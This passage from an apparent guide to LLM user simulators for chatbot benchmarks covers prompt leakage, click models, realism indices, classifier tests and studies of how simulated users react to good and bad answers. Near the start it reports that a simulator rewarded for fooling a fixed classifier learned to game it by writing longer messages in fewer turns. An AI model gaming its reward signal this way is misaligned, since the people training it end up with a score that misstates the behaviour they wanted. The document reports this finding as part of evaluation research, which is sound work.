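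Gul and colleagues' own simulator, UserLM-2.0, failed the check in only 10% of conversations. They first trained it on user messages, then rewarded it for conveying the whole goal and for fooling a classifier that distinguishes simulated users from real ones. They retrained the classifier every 25 steps. When they left the classifier unchanged, the simulator soon learned to fool it by writing longer messages in fewer turns.

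**Writing a hidden assessment first.** A user may be unhappy with an answer without saying so. In one example from *Training User Simulators*, a user asks for a script that uses the tool awk and gets one that uses grep. The user replies that it works and asks how to run it every night. The reply is neutral, but the researchers' label for the user's private opinion is 3 out of 5.

Their simulator writes such an assessment before each reply. If C_{t−1} is the conversation so far, z_t the assessment and u_t the user's next message, the probability of producing both is

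P(z_t, u_t | C_{t−1}) = P(z_t | C_{t−1}) × P(u_t | z_t, C_{t−1}).

The assessment has five parts: a thought, whether the assistant followed the instructions, a rating from 1 to 5, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and a few words of feedback. The model writes them one after another, so each can depend on the earlier ones:

P(z_t | C_{t−1}) = ∏_k P(z_t^k | C_{t−1}, z_t^1, …, z_t^{k−1}).

The researchers created training data by having Gemini 3.1 Pro guess the assessment behind each real WildChat reply. They then trained three sizes of Google's open Gemma 3 model and compared each with a prompted version of the same size.

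| Size | Method | Match with real critiques (F1) | Correlation with people's ratings | Similarity to human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | prompted | 57.3 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 4B | trained, hidden assessment | 69.3 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 12B | prompted | 67.1 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 12B | trained, hidden assessment | 73.0 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 27B | prompted | 72.4 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 27B | trained, hidden assessment | 69.9 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

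F1 is high when the simulator criticises the answers that real users criticised and few others. The ratings in the fourth column come from 909 conversations in which people rated the chatbot themselves. The last column combines ten measures, such as message length, vocabulary and punctuation, and a perfect match scores 1.

The trained simulators write much more like people than the prompted models do. Their advantage in deciding when to criticise shrinks as the models grow, and at 27B the prompted model does better. The difference in correlation at that size could be chance. Prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1, at 79.0, though it probably benefited from having written the labels.

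The hidden assessment doesn't account for the better timing of critiques, either. Models trained on the same messages without it had slightly higher F1 scores, from 72.1 to 74.4. The researchers found that writing down thoughts makes the simulator less likely to complain. A 12B model that wrote only a rating before each reply scored 76.4, but its replies were less like real users'.

The F1 scores also call for caution. Across about 6,000 replies in which the real user had let an answer pass, the prompted 12B Gemma model supposedly never criticised the answer, which is hard to believe of any simulator. With the same prompt, Qwen 2.5 14B was right in only 38% of its critiques. The published figures imply that Qwen criticised about 70% of all answers and the 27B Gemma model about 24%, compared with 37% for real users. The choice of model can therefore nearly triple the amount of criticism in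 a benchmark.

For the running example, a fine-tuned simulator seems best for testing satisfaction estimators, because an estimator shouldn't learn from replies that sound like a chatbot. The hidden rating would help find exchanges in which the user is unhappy but polite. But it is a poor label for satisfaction, because nobody asked the WildChat users how satisfied they were. For testing recovery, a strong prompted model may be more practical, since the builder can ask it for the kind of pushback the test needs.

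### What to put in the prompt

A prompt for the running example might read:

> You typed the question below into a chatbot and got the answer below. Decide what you do next. You can leave, ask for something else or respond to the answer. Many people leave, and most of those who stay don't comment on the answer. If you write a message, write it the way you wrote the question. Return only the message, or the word LEAVE.

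The question and the answer follow, and nothing else.

**The simulator should be given neither the grade nor a reference answer.** If it is given a grade of 1, it can generate a complaint without using the answer itself. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this kind of leakage in conversations about buying shoes, using a simulator trained to act out a stated ending. They gave it the ending that the user "ends frustrated" and ran 500 conversations with each of four assistants. They also tried a different simulator, which was told only that the user had little patience and updated the user's mood after each answer.

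| Assistant | Frustrated real users | Told the user ends frustrated | Told the user has little patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 38.6% |
| Very terse | 11.9% | 75.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 14.6% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% |

When the prompt specified the ending, about three in four simulated users became frustrated regardless of which assistant they had, and the empathetic listener did slightly worse than the others. The assistants' results differed clearly when only the user's patience was fixed in advance, and the empathetic listener ranked first, as it had with real users.

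They explain the problem with a small calculation. Suppose 80% of customers buy product A when a shop's assistant recommends it, and 20% buy product B when the assistant recommends that instead. In the training logs, the assistant recommended each product half the time, so half the customers bought something. A simulator that picks an ending from these logs and acts it out will also buy half the time. If a new assistant always recommends A, real sales rise to 80%, but simulated sales stay at 50%.

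If the prompts for the 2,000 exchanges included the intended grade, the replies would likewise depend on that label and stay much the same if the answers improved. Inversions would also become harder to find, because the simulated user would complain about the better answer and seem to confirm the mistaken grade. Prompted models may be especially prone to this. In Tennenholtz and colleagues' tests, prompted models followed their personas more closely than trained simulators did, and even more closely than the real users whose conversations the personas came from.

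Showing the simulator a reference answer is a less obvious leak. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulator the reference answer or other grading material so that its feedback is accurate. This suits a benchmark that tests whether a system can learn from feedback, or a recovery test in which the user has to point out a planted fault, as in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment. But in a test of satisfaction estimators, it would produce simulated users who notice every mistake. Even without a reference answer, the simulator may draw on knowledge that the person who asked the question didn't have.

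The goal can also leak information if the builder writes it after reading the grade 4 answer. It may include details that only that answer covers, and the simulated user will then find the other three lacking. The original question is usually a sufficient goal for one reply.

The simulated user needs a way to leave without replying. Otherwise, all 2,000 answers get a reply, including the 800 or so that real users might have ignored. But offering the option isn't enough. Gul and colleagues told prompted models to end the conversation once they had what they wanted, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 22% of conversations. The builder should first try the prompt on a few hundred real conversations and adjust the wording until the simulator leaves about as often as the users did. When a simulated user leaves, the builder should keep the exchange in the benchmark with an empty reply, because dropping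 these exchanges would leave a sample of unusually talkative users.

**Length.** WildChat users averaged 113 words per message in Tennenholtz and colleagues' sample, probably because some paste in whole documents, while the shoe shoppers averaged about 12. A 20-word limit would suit the shoppers but make simulated WildChat messages too short. A better start is to prompt the simulator to match the style of the question. The builder can then compare the spread of lengths with that of real replies to similar questions.

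Simulating several replies per answer makes differences in quality easier to detect, because a single reply is only one of many the user might have typed. Suppose a poor answer has a 30% chance of drawing a complaint and a good answer to the same question has a 10% chance. With one reply each, only the poor answer gets a complaint in 27% of cases, only the good one does in 7%, and the two don't differ in the other 66%. With ten replies each, the poor answer gets more complaints than the good one in about 81% of cases.

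Generating ten replies to each answer, or 20,000 in total, is worthwhile if the builder wants to know how users would react to each particular answer. One reply per answer is enough to estimate the average complaint rate at each grade, since each grade has 500 answers. If the builder generates ten replies and keeps one, the choice should be random, because keeping the most interesting reply would fill the benchmark with pushback.

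### Replies as button presses

A user's reaction can also be a click on a like or dislike button. In MemoryBench, a model scores most answers from 1 to 10, and the score S determines the probability of each click:

P(like | S) = c_L / (1 + e^{−1.5(S − 7.5)})

P(dislike | S) = c_D / (1 + e^{1.5(S − 4.5)})

Otherwise, the simulated user clicks neither button. The probability of a like rises with the score and levels off near c_L, about 8.6%, while the probability of a dislike rises as the score falls and levels off near c_D, about 15%. Ai and colleagues set these two constants so that 6.5% of all answers get a click and 86% of the clicks are likes, figures from earlier research on real users. On tasks with long answers, the simulated user may also copy the text, which is four times as probable as a like.

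If the four grades in the running example corresponded to scores of 3, 5, 7 and 9, the 2,000 answers would get about 150 clicks:

| Grade | Score | Chance of a like | Chance of a dislike | Expected clicks on 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.01% | 13.7% | 69 dislikes |
| 2 | 5 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 1 like, 24 dislikes |
| 3 | 7 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 14 likes, 2 dislikes |
| 4 | 9 | 7.7% | 0.02% | 39 likes |

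Dislikes outnumber likes in this benchmark because half of its answers are bad. Ai and colleagues aimed for six likes to every dislike, but about 91% of the answers they used to set the constants had scores of 7 or more. Changing the constants to restore the usual ratio would be a mistake, because a person's reaction to an answer shouldn't depend on how many bad answers other people got.

The overall click rate varies between products. In the logs behind UXBench, for example, dislikes were far rarer than MemoryBench's settings would make them. A builder with access to a product's production data should use that product's rates. The scores should also come from a model that reads the answer without seeing its grade, because otherwise the clicks would only repeat the grade.

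### When a fixed reply is better

The builder can generate all 2,000 replies once and store them, so that every system gets the same exchanges. A live simulator, which writes a new reply during each test, is necessary only if it must react to what the chatbot has just written. Even then the benefit may be small, as OpenAI's researchers found that simulating extra turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts of misbehaviour rates.

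For some tests, the builder can write the reply by hand instead of using a simulator. To test whether a chatbot abandons correct answers under pressure, the builder can add "are you sure? i read that you should throw it out" to every good answer about the starter. Every chatbot then faces the same challenge, and a person can check in advance that the claim is false. With a live simulator, one chatbot might face a polite doubt and another an angry rant, and the difference in their scores would partly reflect the tone of the replies. Updating the simulator model could also change the scores of chatbots that hadn't changed.

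Fixed replies also suit tests of whether a chatbot can recover from a fault planted in an answer, because the builder can write one reply that names the fault and another that only says the answer is wrong. FB-Bench uses feedback written in advance.

A fixed reply has to make sense after the answer it follows. "So do i throw it out or not" works after the vague answer about hygiene but would be strange after one that begins with "No". General replies such as "are you sure?" fit almost anywhere, but they test only how the chatbot handles vague doubt. Such replies are useless for testing satisfaction estimators, because a reply that is the same after every answer doesn't show which answers satisfied the user.

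## Comparing simulated replies with real ones

A simulator has *level fidelity* if its users leave, complain, give thanks or type three-word replies about as often as real users do. A builder has to check this on conversations outside the 2,000 exchanges, where real users' reactions were recorded, because no real person replied to the answers in those exchanges.

### Giving the simulator a real conversation

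The builder takes a few thousand real conversations, cuts each one off after one of the assistant's answers, and gives what remains to the simulator, which writes a reply or leaves. The builder then has a real and a simulated reaction to each answer. Some of the cuts should fall where the real user left, because otherwise the builder can't tell whether the simulator leaves often enough. The simulator also must not have been trained on these conversations, which rules out most of WildChat for UserLM-8b.

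Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Real or Robotic?*, ran this test on 2,000 English WildChat conversations with nine open models and 46 prompts, which gave 828,000 simulated replies. They compared these with the real replies on 21 measures, such as length, punctuation, politeness and topic. Twelve people who wrote the next message for some of the conversations came no closer to the original users than the models did in vocabulary, meaning or style, and did better only on sentence structure. If other people can't predict an individual reply, a simulator shouldn't have to either, so it is fairer to compare whole sets of simulated and real replies.

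People were better than the models at predicting when a conversation would end. The models continued 87.1% to 98.6% of conversations and did worse than a coin flip at picking the ones that ended. The prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Simulated replies were most realistic when the real user wrote like a chatbot, politely, at length and with few typos.

Ivey and colleagues mainly report correlations, which can't show on their own that measurements of simulated replies are close to those of real ones. For example, if every simulated reply were exactly three times as long as the real one, the lengths would correlate perfectly.

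Other studies give the simulator only a goal and let it hold a whole conversation with a chatbot. This can reveal faults that don't show in a single reply, such as repetition. However, the simulated users see different answers than the real users did, often from a newer and better chatbot, and may complain less for that reason alone. The prefix test avoids this problem.

### Length, wording and missing friction

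Length is the easiest property to compare, and prompted models usually get it wrong. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated search users, the default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message and real users wrote 12.8. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports 54.6 words for simulated users and 9.2 for real ones in customer-service conversations. Generated personas reduced the simulated average to 11.4 words and raised the average overlap between simulated and human behaviour, across 19 features, from 56% to 79%.

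In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison. They selected about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, covering 16 domains from nutrition to job applications, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. They then compared the real and simulated users on eight dimensions: length, language complexity, errors, intent, feedback, emotion, personal information and knowledge of the subject.

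For behaviours that fall into categories, such as kinds of feedback, they used the total variation distance,

½ Σ |p_i − q_i|,

where p_i and q_i are the shares of category i among real and simulated users. It equals the share of simulated messages that would have to change category for the two sets to match. For counts, such as language errors, they used the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the simulated values would have to change.

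| User | Words per conversation | Average error rate | Distance from real error rates | Distance from real feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 150 | 9.2 | – | – |
| UserLM-8b | 90 | 10.8 | 1.9 | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 27.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 27.6% |

The error columns show why comparing averages isn't enough. GPT-5.2's average is closer to the real average than UserLM-8b's, but its distance is twice as large, so many of its conversations must have too many errors or too few.

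Most prompted users wrote more, made fewer mistakes, revealed more about themselves and praised the chatbot more than real users did. Liu, Yun and colleagues say such users lack *friction*, the typos, missing context and complaints that make real users hard to help. A chatbot tested without friction may look better than it is. Some of the extra praise may be deserved, because the prompted users talked to GPT-4o-mini and many of the real users had talked to weaker chatbots. The extra words and personal details are harder to explain that way.

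Simulated users disclosed even more personal information when given a persona written for the task. For GPT-5.2, the distance from real users on this measure rose from 58% to 91.5%, and the average conversation grew to 2,102 words. For example, a simulated baker with a detailed persona might well explain who gave them the starter before asking about the smell.

UserLM-8b came closest to real users overall, although its low word count is partly artificial because the researchers rejected any message outside 3 to 25 words. It also failed to reproduce some differences between domains, such as real users expressing sadness more often when writing songs and poems. A builder should therefore check rates separately for each kind of question. The overall complaint rate could match that of real users even if simulated users complained too little about code and too much about recipes.

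### Scoring behaviours with the User-Sim Index

The Sørensen–Dice coefficient turns the rates of one behaviour into a score from 0 to 100. If M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate,

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

Suppose real users push back on 15% of answers and simulated users on 5%. The score is 100 × 2 × 5 / (5 + 15) = 50. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so a simulator that pushed back on 45% of answers would also score 50. Rates of 1% for simulated users and 3% for real ones would give the same score, though in a small sample that difference could easily be due to chance. A simulator that pushed back at the right rate but on the wrong answers would score 100, even though it would lack effect fidelity.

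Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, built an index largely from such scores. They used τ-bench, a benchmark where a chatbot works as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. A simulated customer has a task, such as returning an air purifier, and the agent can look up and change records. A program then checks whether the database is in the correct final state. The researchers replaced the simulated customer with 451 people across 165 tasks. Three separate groups covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also compare one group of people with another. Then 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

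The User-Sim Index is the average of six parts:

(D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

The four D scores are averages of Dice scores. For ECE, the researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and measured the gap in each group between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each group by its number of tasks. Eval is 100 × (1 − MAE), where MAE is the average difference between a model's and people's ratings of the same conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

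| Part | What it covers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | style, such as length and politeness | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| D2 | how much information users give, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| D3 | uncertainty, questions and pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| D4 | frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| 100 × (1 − ECE) | the agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Eval | ratings of the conversation | 74.3 | 97.4 |
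| Index | average | 76.0 | 92.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. About two-thirds of the gap between it and real people comes from style and ratings. Other models had similar problems with style. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's messages, and 49.0% contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's. In the air purifier task, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three.

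Models also inflated the quality ratings. GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey as the people, and its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than theirs by 55% of the scale. Its overall score was higher by 18% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. People also considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the program's check of the database. Some of those may be real failures that a customer couldn't see, and others may be due to known errors in τ-bench's tasks.

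Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to fix the behaviour with a prompt based on their findings. On 50 tasks, the prompt reduced GPT-5-mini's rate of polite messages from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and messages with long dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

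The index gives style the same weight as the agent's success, which makes little sense if a benchmark's results don't depend on style. Most of the behaviour scores come from word lists and simple text patterns, and D4 counts words that express frustration anywhere in the conversation, even if the agent hasn't just made a mistake. The people were also only playing customers and had no real purifier to return. GPT-5 screened out those who played their part badly, and in a test on 51 conversations it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject untidy conversations, real customers may be even less like the simulators than the index suggests.

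### Classifiers and clusters of behaviour

A classifier can detect differences between real and simulated replies that the builder didn't think to measure. The builder trains it on half of the replies and tests whether it can tell real from simulated in the other half. In AutoSim's test, the classifier scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompt changes, including adding examples of real users' terse queries, brought the simulated users' averages closer to those of real users, but the score never fell below 0.85.

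Naous and colleagues used Pangram, a ready-made detector of AI-written text. On average, it gave real users' messages a 90% chance of being human-written, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b's messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. A classifier trained on UserLM-8b's own output would probably be a harder test for that model.

A classifier may tell simulated replies from real ones by something trivial, such as a capital letter at the start of every message, and its accuracy doesn't show the builder what to fix. Low accuracy can also be misleading, since a reply like "nope" contains little evidence of whether it is real. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) therefore recommends combining a classifier with an LLM judge and human ratings. In that study, a fine-tuned model with only half a billion parameters did well, while prompted GPT-4o-mini got very low realism scores from both people and the classifier.

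Grouping users by behaviour gives more detail. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, did this for 24 simulators, using 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described each user's behaviour, including how they made requests, gave context and reacted to answers. Software then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. If P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of real and simulated users in cluster c, and M is the average of P and Q, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

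JS = ½ Σ P(c) log(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log(Q(c)/M(c)).

It is zero when real and simulated users are spread across the clusters in the same way.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
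| GPT-5.4 and UserLM-8b, mixed | 0.257 | 0.401 |

Most simulators behaved much like one another. Qwen3.5-122B diverged from the other simulators by 0.14 on average, but from real users by 0.39 on coding and 0.58 on writing. Agreement between several simulators is therefore weak evidence that any of them is realistic.

Mixing simulators that behave differently helped a little. Mathematically, an equal mix can't be further from real users on this measure than the average of its two simulators, so a mix should be compared with the better of the two. GPT-5.4 mixed with UserLM-8b was closer to real users than the better one alone on writing, but not on coding. Gemma 4 31B mixed with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, did worse than Gemma alone on both tasks.

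The clusters also show which simulated behaviors to fix. When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated a coding user, it asked for alternatives and rejected solutions about as often as real users did. But it thanked, greeted and said goodbye too often, and gave terse orders too rarely.

These results depend on clustering the descriptions. When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw conversations instead, every simulator looked close to real users, which they attributed to shared words and subjects. The simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B, whereas the real ones had talked to older versions of ChatGPT, so some of the measured gap may come from the different assistants. The comparison between two groups of real users doesn't correct for this.

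### Whether a stronger model makes a better simulated user

In the coding part of that audit, two of the strongest models came closest to real users. But within families, only Gemma and OpenAI's open models improved consistently with size, and Llama 3.1 8B did better than Llama 3.3 70B. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that higher Chatbot Arena ratings were associated with a higher User-Sim Index only among the GPT models. Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on only two of six tests of user simulation. The larger of their own two trained simulators beat the smaller on all six, which suggests that size helps more once a model has been trained on users' messages.

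Using a stronger model also improves some parts of user simulation more than others. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro timed its criticism best but scored only 0.64 for similarity to human writing, lower than any of the trained Gemma models. For UXBench Pro, Hong and colleagues gave 12 models examples of a real user's past messages. This made the wording more realistic for 11 of them but didn't consistently improve their feedback behaviour.

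Training on users' messages also has drawbacks. Gul and colleagues found that, for most fine-tuned simulators, 18.6% to 50.5% of messages did nothing to advance the user's goal, compared with 6.9% of real messages. A trained simulator called HumanLM-opinion almost tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the coding audit but scored only 46.9 on the User-Sim Index. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think such models have trouble following τ-bench's detailed instructions. This matters less in the running example, where the simulator writes one reply and needs no instructions about an order number. The builder should compare a few candidates on prefixes like those in the benchmark, since neither a model's general ability nor its realism on another task reliably predicts its realism on this one.

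### Which realism measures predict anything useful

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the measures themselves by planting faults in a simulator, as a benchmark builder does with answers. They used real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on projects such as web apps and games. For each session they ran a normal simulated user and a faulty one, and checked whether the measures scored the faulty one lower. The ten faults included pursuing a different goal, approving broken work, stopping too early, writing in another language and favouring one agent.

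A set of measures detected a fault if at least one of its scores reliably fell. Of three earlier sets, those from the SimulatorArena and SWE-Together projects each detected six of the ten faults, and the one from the VISTA project detected five. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none, perhaps partly because its word lists suit English customer-service conversations. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own set detected all ten, but they chose both the faults and the measures, so the comparison favours their set.

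Some faults even improved a simulator's scores. The normal simulated users talked longer than real users, so cutting their sessions short made them look more realistic, even though they left before checking the work. VISTA's best measure almost always scored groups of users who approved broken work higher than normal groups. In the running example, a simulator that accepts bad answers could look realistic in the same way, because real users often don't challenge bad answers.

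The researchers then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. They scored how closely a ranking of nine agents based on each simulator's feedback matched a ranking based on real users' reactions. They also scored how closely the simulated users resembled real users as a group, and how well each one kept to the goal, requirements and manner of the person it imitated.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Likeness as a group | Likeness to each person |
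|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena's, with GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile-based, with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's, with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

Across these six simulators, how well a simulator ranks the agents has a rank correlation of about zero with how closely it resembles real users as a group, and about 0.5 with how closely it resembles each person. Six simulators are too few to trust either figure, but they give no support for choosing a simulator by its group statistics alone. The simulators also differ little in how well they rank the agents. The published correlations imply that, of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents, SimulatorArena's simulator put about 30 in the same order as real users did, and the one with Sonnet 5 put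 about 26.

A high score on a general test of simulation doesn't guarantee useful results either. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the trained 9B simulator scored 65.7 on an index of simulation skills, slightly above Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, but came last here at ranking agents. AutoSim gives some evidence that realism can matter. Retraining its simulator closed the gap the classifier had detected and removed a bias in the evaluation, which prompt changes had failed to do.

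A builder should measure the behaviours that affect the benchmark's results. For satisfaction estimators, these are how often users leave, complain, give thanks or change the subject, and any wording that reveals a complaint is simulated. For recovery tests, whether the pushback addresses the actual fault matters more than whether its length is typical.

The builder should adjust the simulator's prompt on one set of prefixes and run the final test on another. With 2,000 real replies in the final test, a real criticism rate of 14% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. The builder can estimate how much difference to expect from chance by comparing two random halves of the real replies, but the comparison between simulated and real replies must then use groups of the same size.

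## Testing whether simulated users react to good and bad answers as people do

Simulated users can complain as often as real users do, but about different answers than real users would. This matters most in a benchmark with graded answers, because a simulated reply that would be the same after any of the four answers adds nothing to the exchange.

### Measuring the effect of a worse answer

Suppose real users complain about 10% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A builder tries three simulators on equal numbers of both:

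| | Complaints about good answers | Complaints about bad answers | Average | Effect of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 10% | 30% | 20% | +20 points |
| Simulator A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Simulator B | 0% | 40% | 20% | +40 points |
| Simulator C | 25% | 45% | 35% | +20 points |

*Effect fidelity* means that simulated users change their behaviour as much as real users do when the answer changes. To measure it, the builder compares the two effects:

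gap = (S_bad − S_good) − (R_bad − R_good),

where S and R are the complaint rates of simulated and real users. The gap is −20 points for A, +20 for B and zero for C.

Simulators A and B both complain about 20% of all answers, so they would pass any check of overall rates, including the behaviour scores in the User-Sim Index. In the running example, A's complaints would be unrelated to the answers' grades. B's would match the grades too closely, because they would all follow bad answers, whereas a quarter of real users' complaints follow good ones. A satisfaction estimator could do very well on B's replies and then misread many real complaints. C complains far too often, but its complaint rate rises by the right amount when answers are bad, so it is suitable for comparing answers but not for estimating how often users complain.

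### Shoppers with a helpful or a poor assistant

The strongest evidence comes from *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes and shoes by chatting with an assistant, as if buying for themselves. The experiment randomly assigned about 80% of the shopping tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to a deliberately poor one. The poor assistant was prompted to misread keywords slightly, dwell on the shopper's least important requirement, add fun facts and return to questions the shopper had already answered. Its product search also used incomplete descriptions. Because the assignment was random, differences between the two groups of conversations should come from the assistant and not from the kind of person who used it.

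The experiment produced 4,146 conversations with 14,736 turns. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and marked how they had felt at each turn. They reported satisfaction 38% of the time with the helpful assistant and 23% with the poor one. They reported frustration 6% of the time with the helpful assistant and only 16% with the poor one, even though it was designed to be confusing. A simulated user who loses patience with every grade 1 answer is therefore probably overreacting.

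Meshi and colleagues then tested three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. One had only a prompt, which allowed it to leave if it got too annoyed. Another received three similar real conversations before writing each message, and the third was fine-tuned on real conversations. In the main test, the two simulators that used real data had only conversations with the helpful assistant to draw on, but had to talk to the poor one. A simulator in a benchmark faces a similar problem, since the deliberately bad answers may be unlike anything in its training data.

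The prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient, according to a summary by Meshi and Goldman (2026), also titled *ConvApparel*. The other two became more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as real shoppers did. The table shows how much each simulator's behaviour with the poor assistant differed from that of real shoppers, measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

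| Behaviour | Prompted | Shown real examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Criticising a product | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 |

These distances describe behaviour with the poor assistant only. They don't measure how much each simulator's behaviour changed when the assistant got worse, which Meshi and colleagues show only in charts. A simulator that always wrote slightly annoyed replies could get low distances without reacting to the quality of the answers.

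The comparison between the two data-driven simulators is also shaky. Meshi and colleagues write that the one with examples adapted better, but in their table the fine-tuned one is closer to real shoppers on 8 of 11 behaviours. The fine-tuned simulator trained without data from the poor assistant was also closer on eight behaviours than a version trained on both assistants. It is hard to see why less relevant data would help, so some of these differences may be noise between training runs. Both simulators' advantage over the prompted one is more convincing, because it holds for 9 or 10 of the 11 behaviours.

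Simulated users have no feelings to report, so measuring their frustration requires a judge. In this study, the LLM judge's ratings showed a larger difference between the assistants than the shoppers' own ratings did. They were also a poor guide to how individual shoppers felt, with rank correlations of about 0.17, and human readers did no better. A builder should therefore have the same judge rate both the real and the simulated conversations, because comparing a judge's ratings of simulated users with real users' ratings of themselves would mix the simulator's errors with the judge's.

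### When the assistant disagrees with the user

*ConvApparel* covers only one kind of bad assistant in one kind of shop. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) tested a different change in the assistant's behaviour by searching WildChat for places where a user had stated a view and the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed it. Software ranked the candidates, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the final selection without seeing the user's next message. This gave 868 challenges and 953 endorsements, each from a different conversation.

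Each simulator received the prefix and wrote the user's next message or left. GPT-6.1 Sol then labelled real and simulated messages as pushback or not, without knowing which were which. Huang's *stance gap*, D, is the same calculation as before, with challenges in place of bad answers and endorsements in place of good ones. For the main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, it is

D = (27.1% − 27.1%) − (20.5% − 8.2%) = −12.3 points,

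or −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to −0.08. Real users who replied pushed back two and a half times as often after a challenge as after an endorsement, while Luna pushed back equally often after both.

| Simulator | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Stance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +0.05 |
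| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −0.05 |

Sol's gap could be zero, since its interval runs from −0.08 to +0.01. The Claude figures come from only 200 conversations, too few to tell whether Haiku behaves more like Luna or real users. Sonnet pushed back more than twice as often as real users, yet the difference between its two rates was close to theirs, so a simulated user can react to answer quality about as much as real users do even when its overall rate of pushback is very different.

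Luna's result depends partly on what counts as pushback. After 21.2% of challenges, Luna replied that the assistant had misread the request, along the lines of "I meant the smell, not the colour", compared with 5.7% for real users. Huang's coding rules treat such messages as repairs of a misunderstanding, but a language model classified about half of 40 such messages as insisting on the same point in other words. If 30% to 50% of the repairs are really pushback, the gap between Luna and real users shrinks to between −0.08 and −0.05, and if all of them are, it disappears.

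**The pull of correctness.** Huang also had a model judge whether the assistant's position was right.

| Assistant's behaviour | Judged | Real users push back | Luna pushes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user | right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenges the user | wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorses the user | right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses the user | wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

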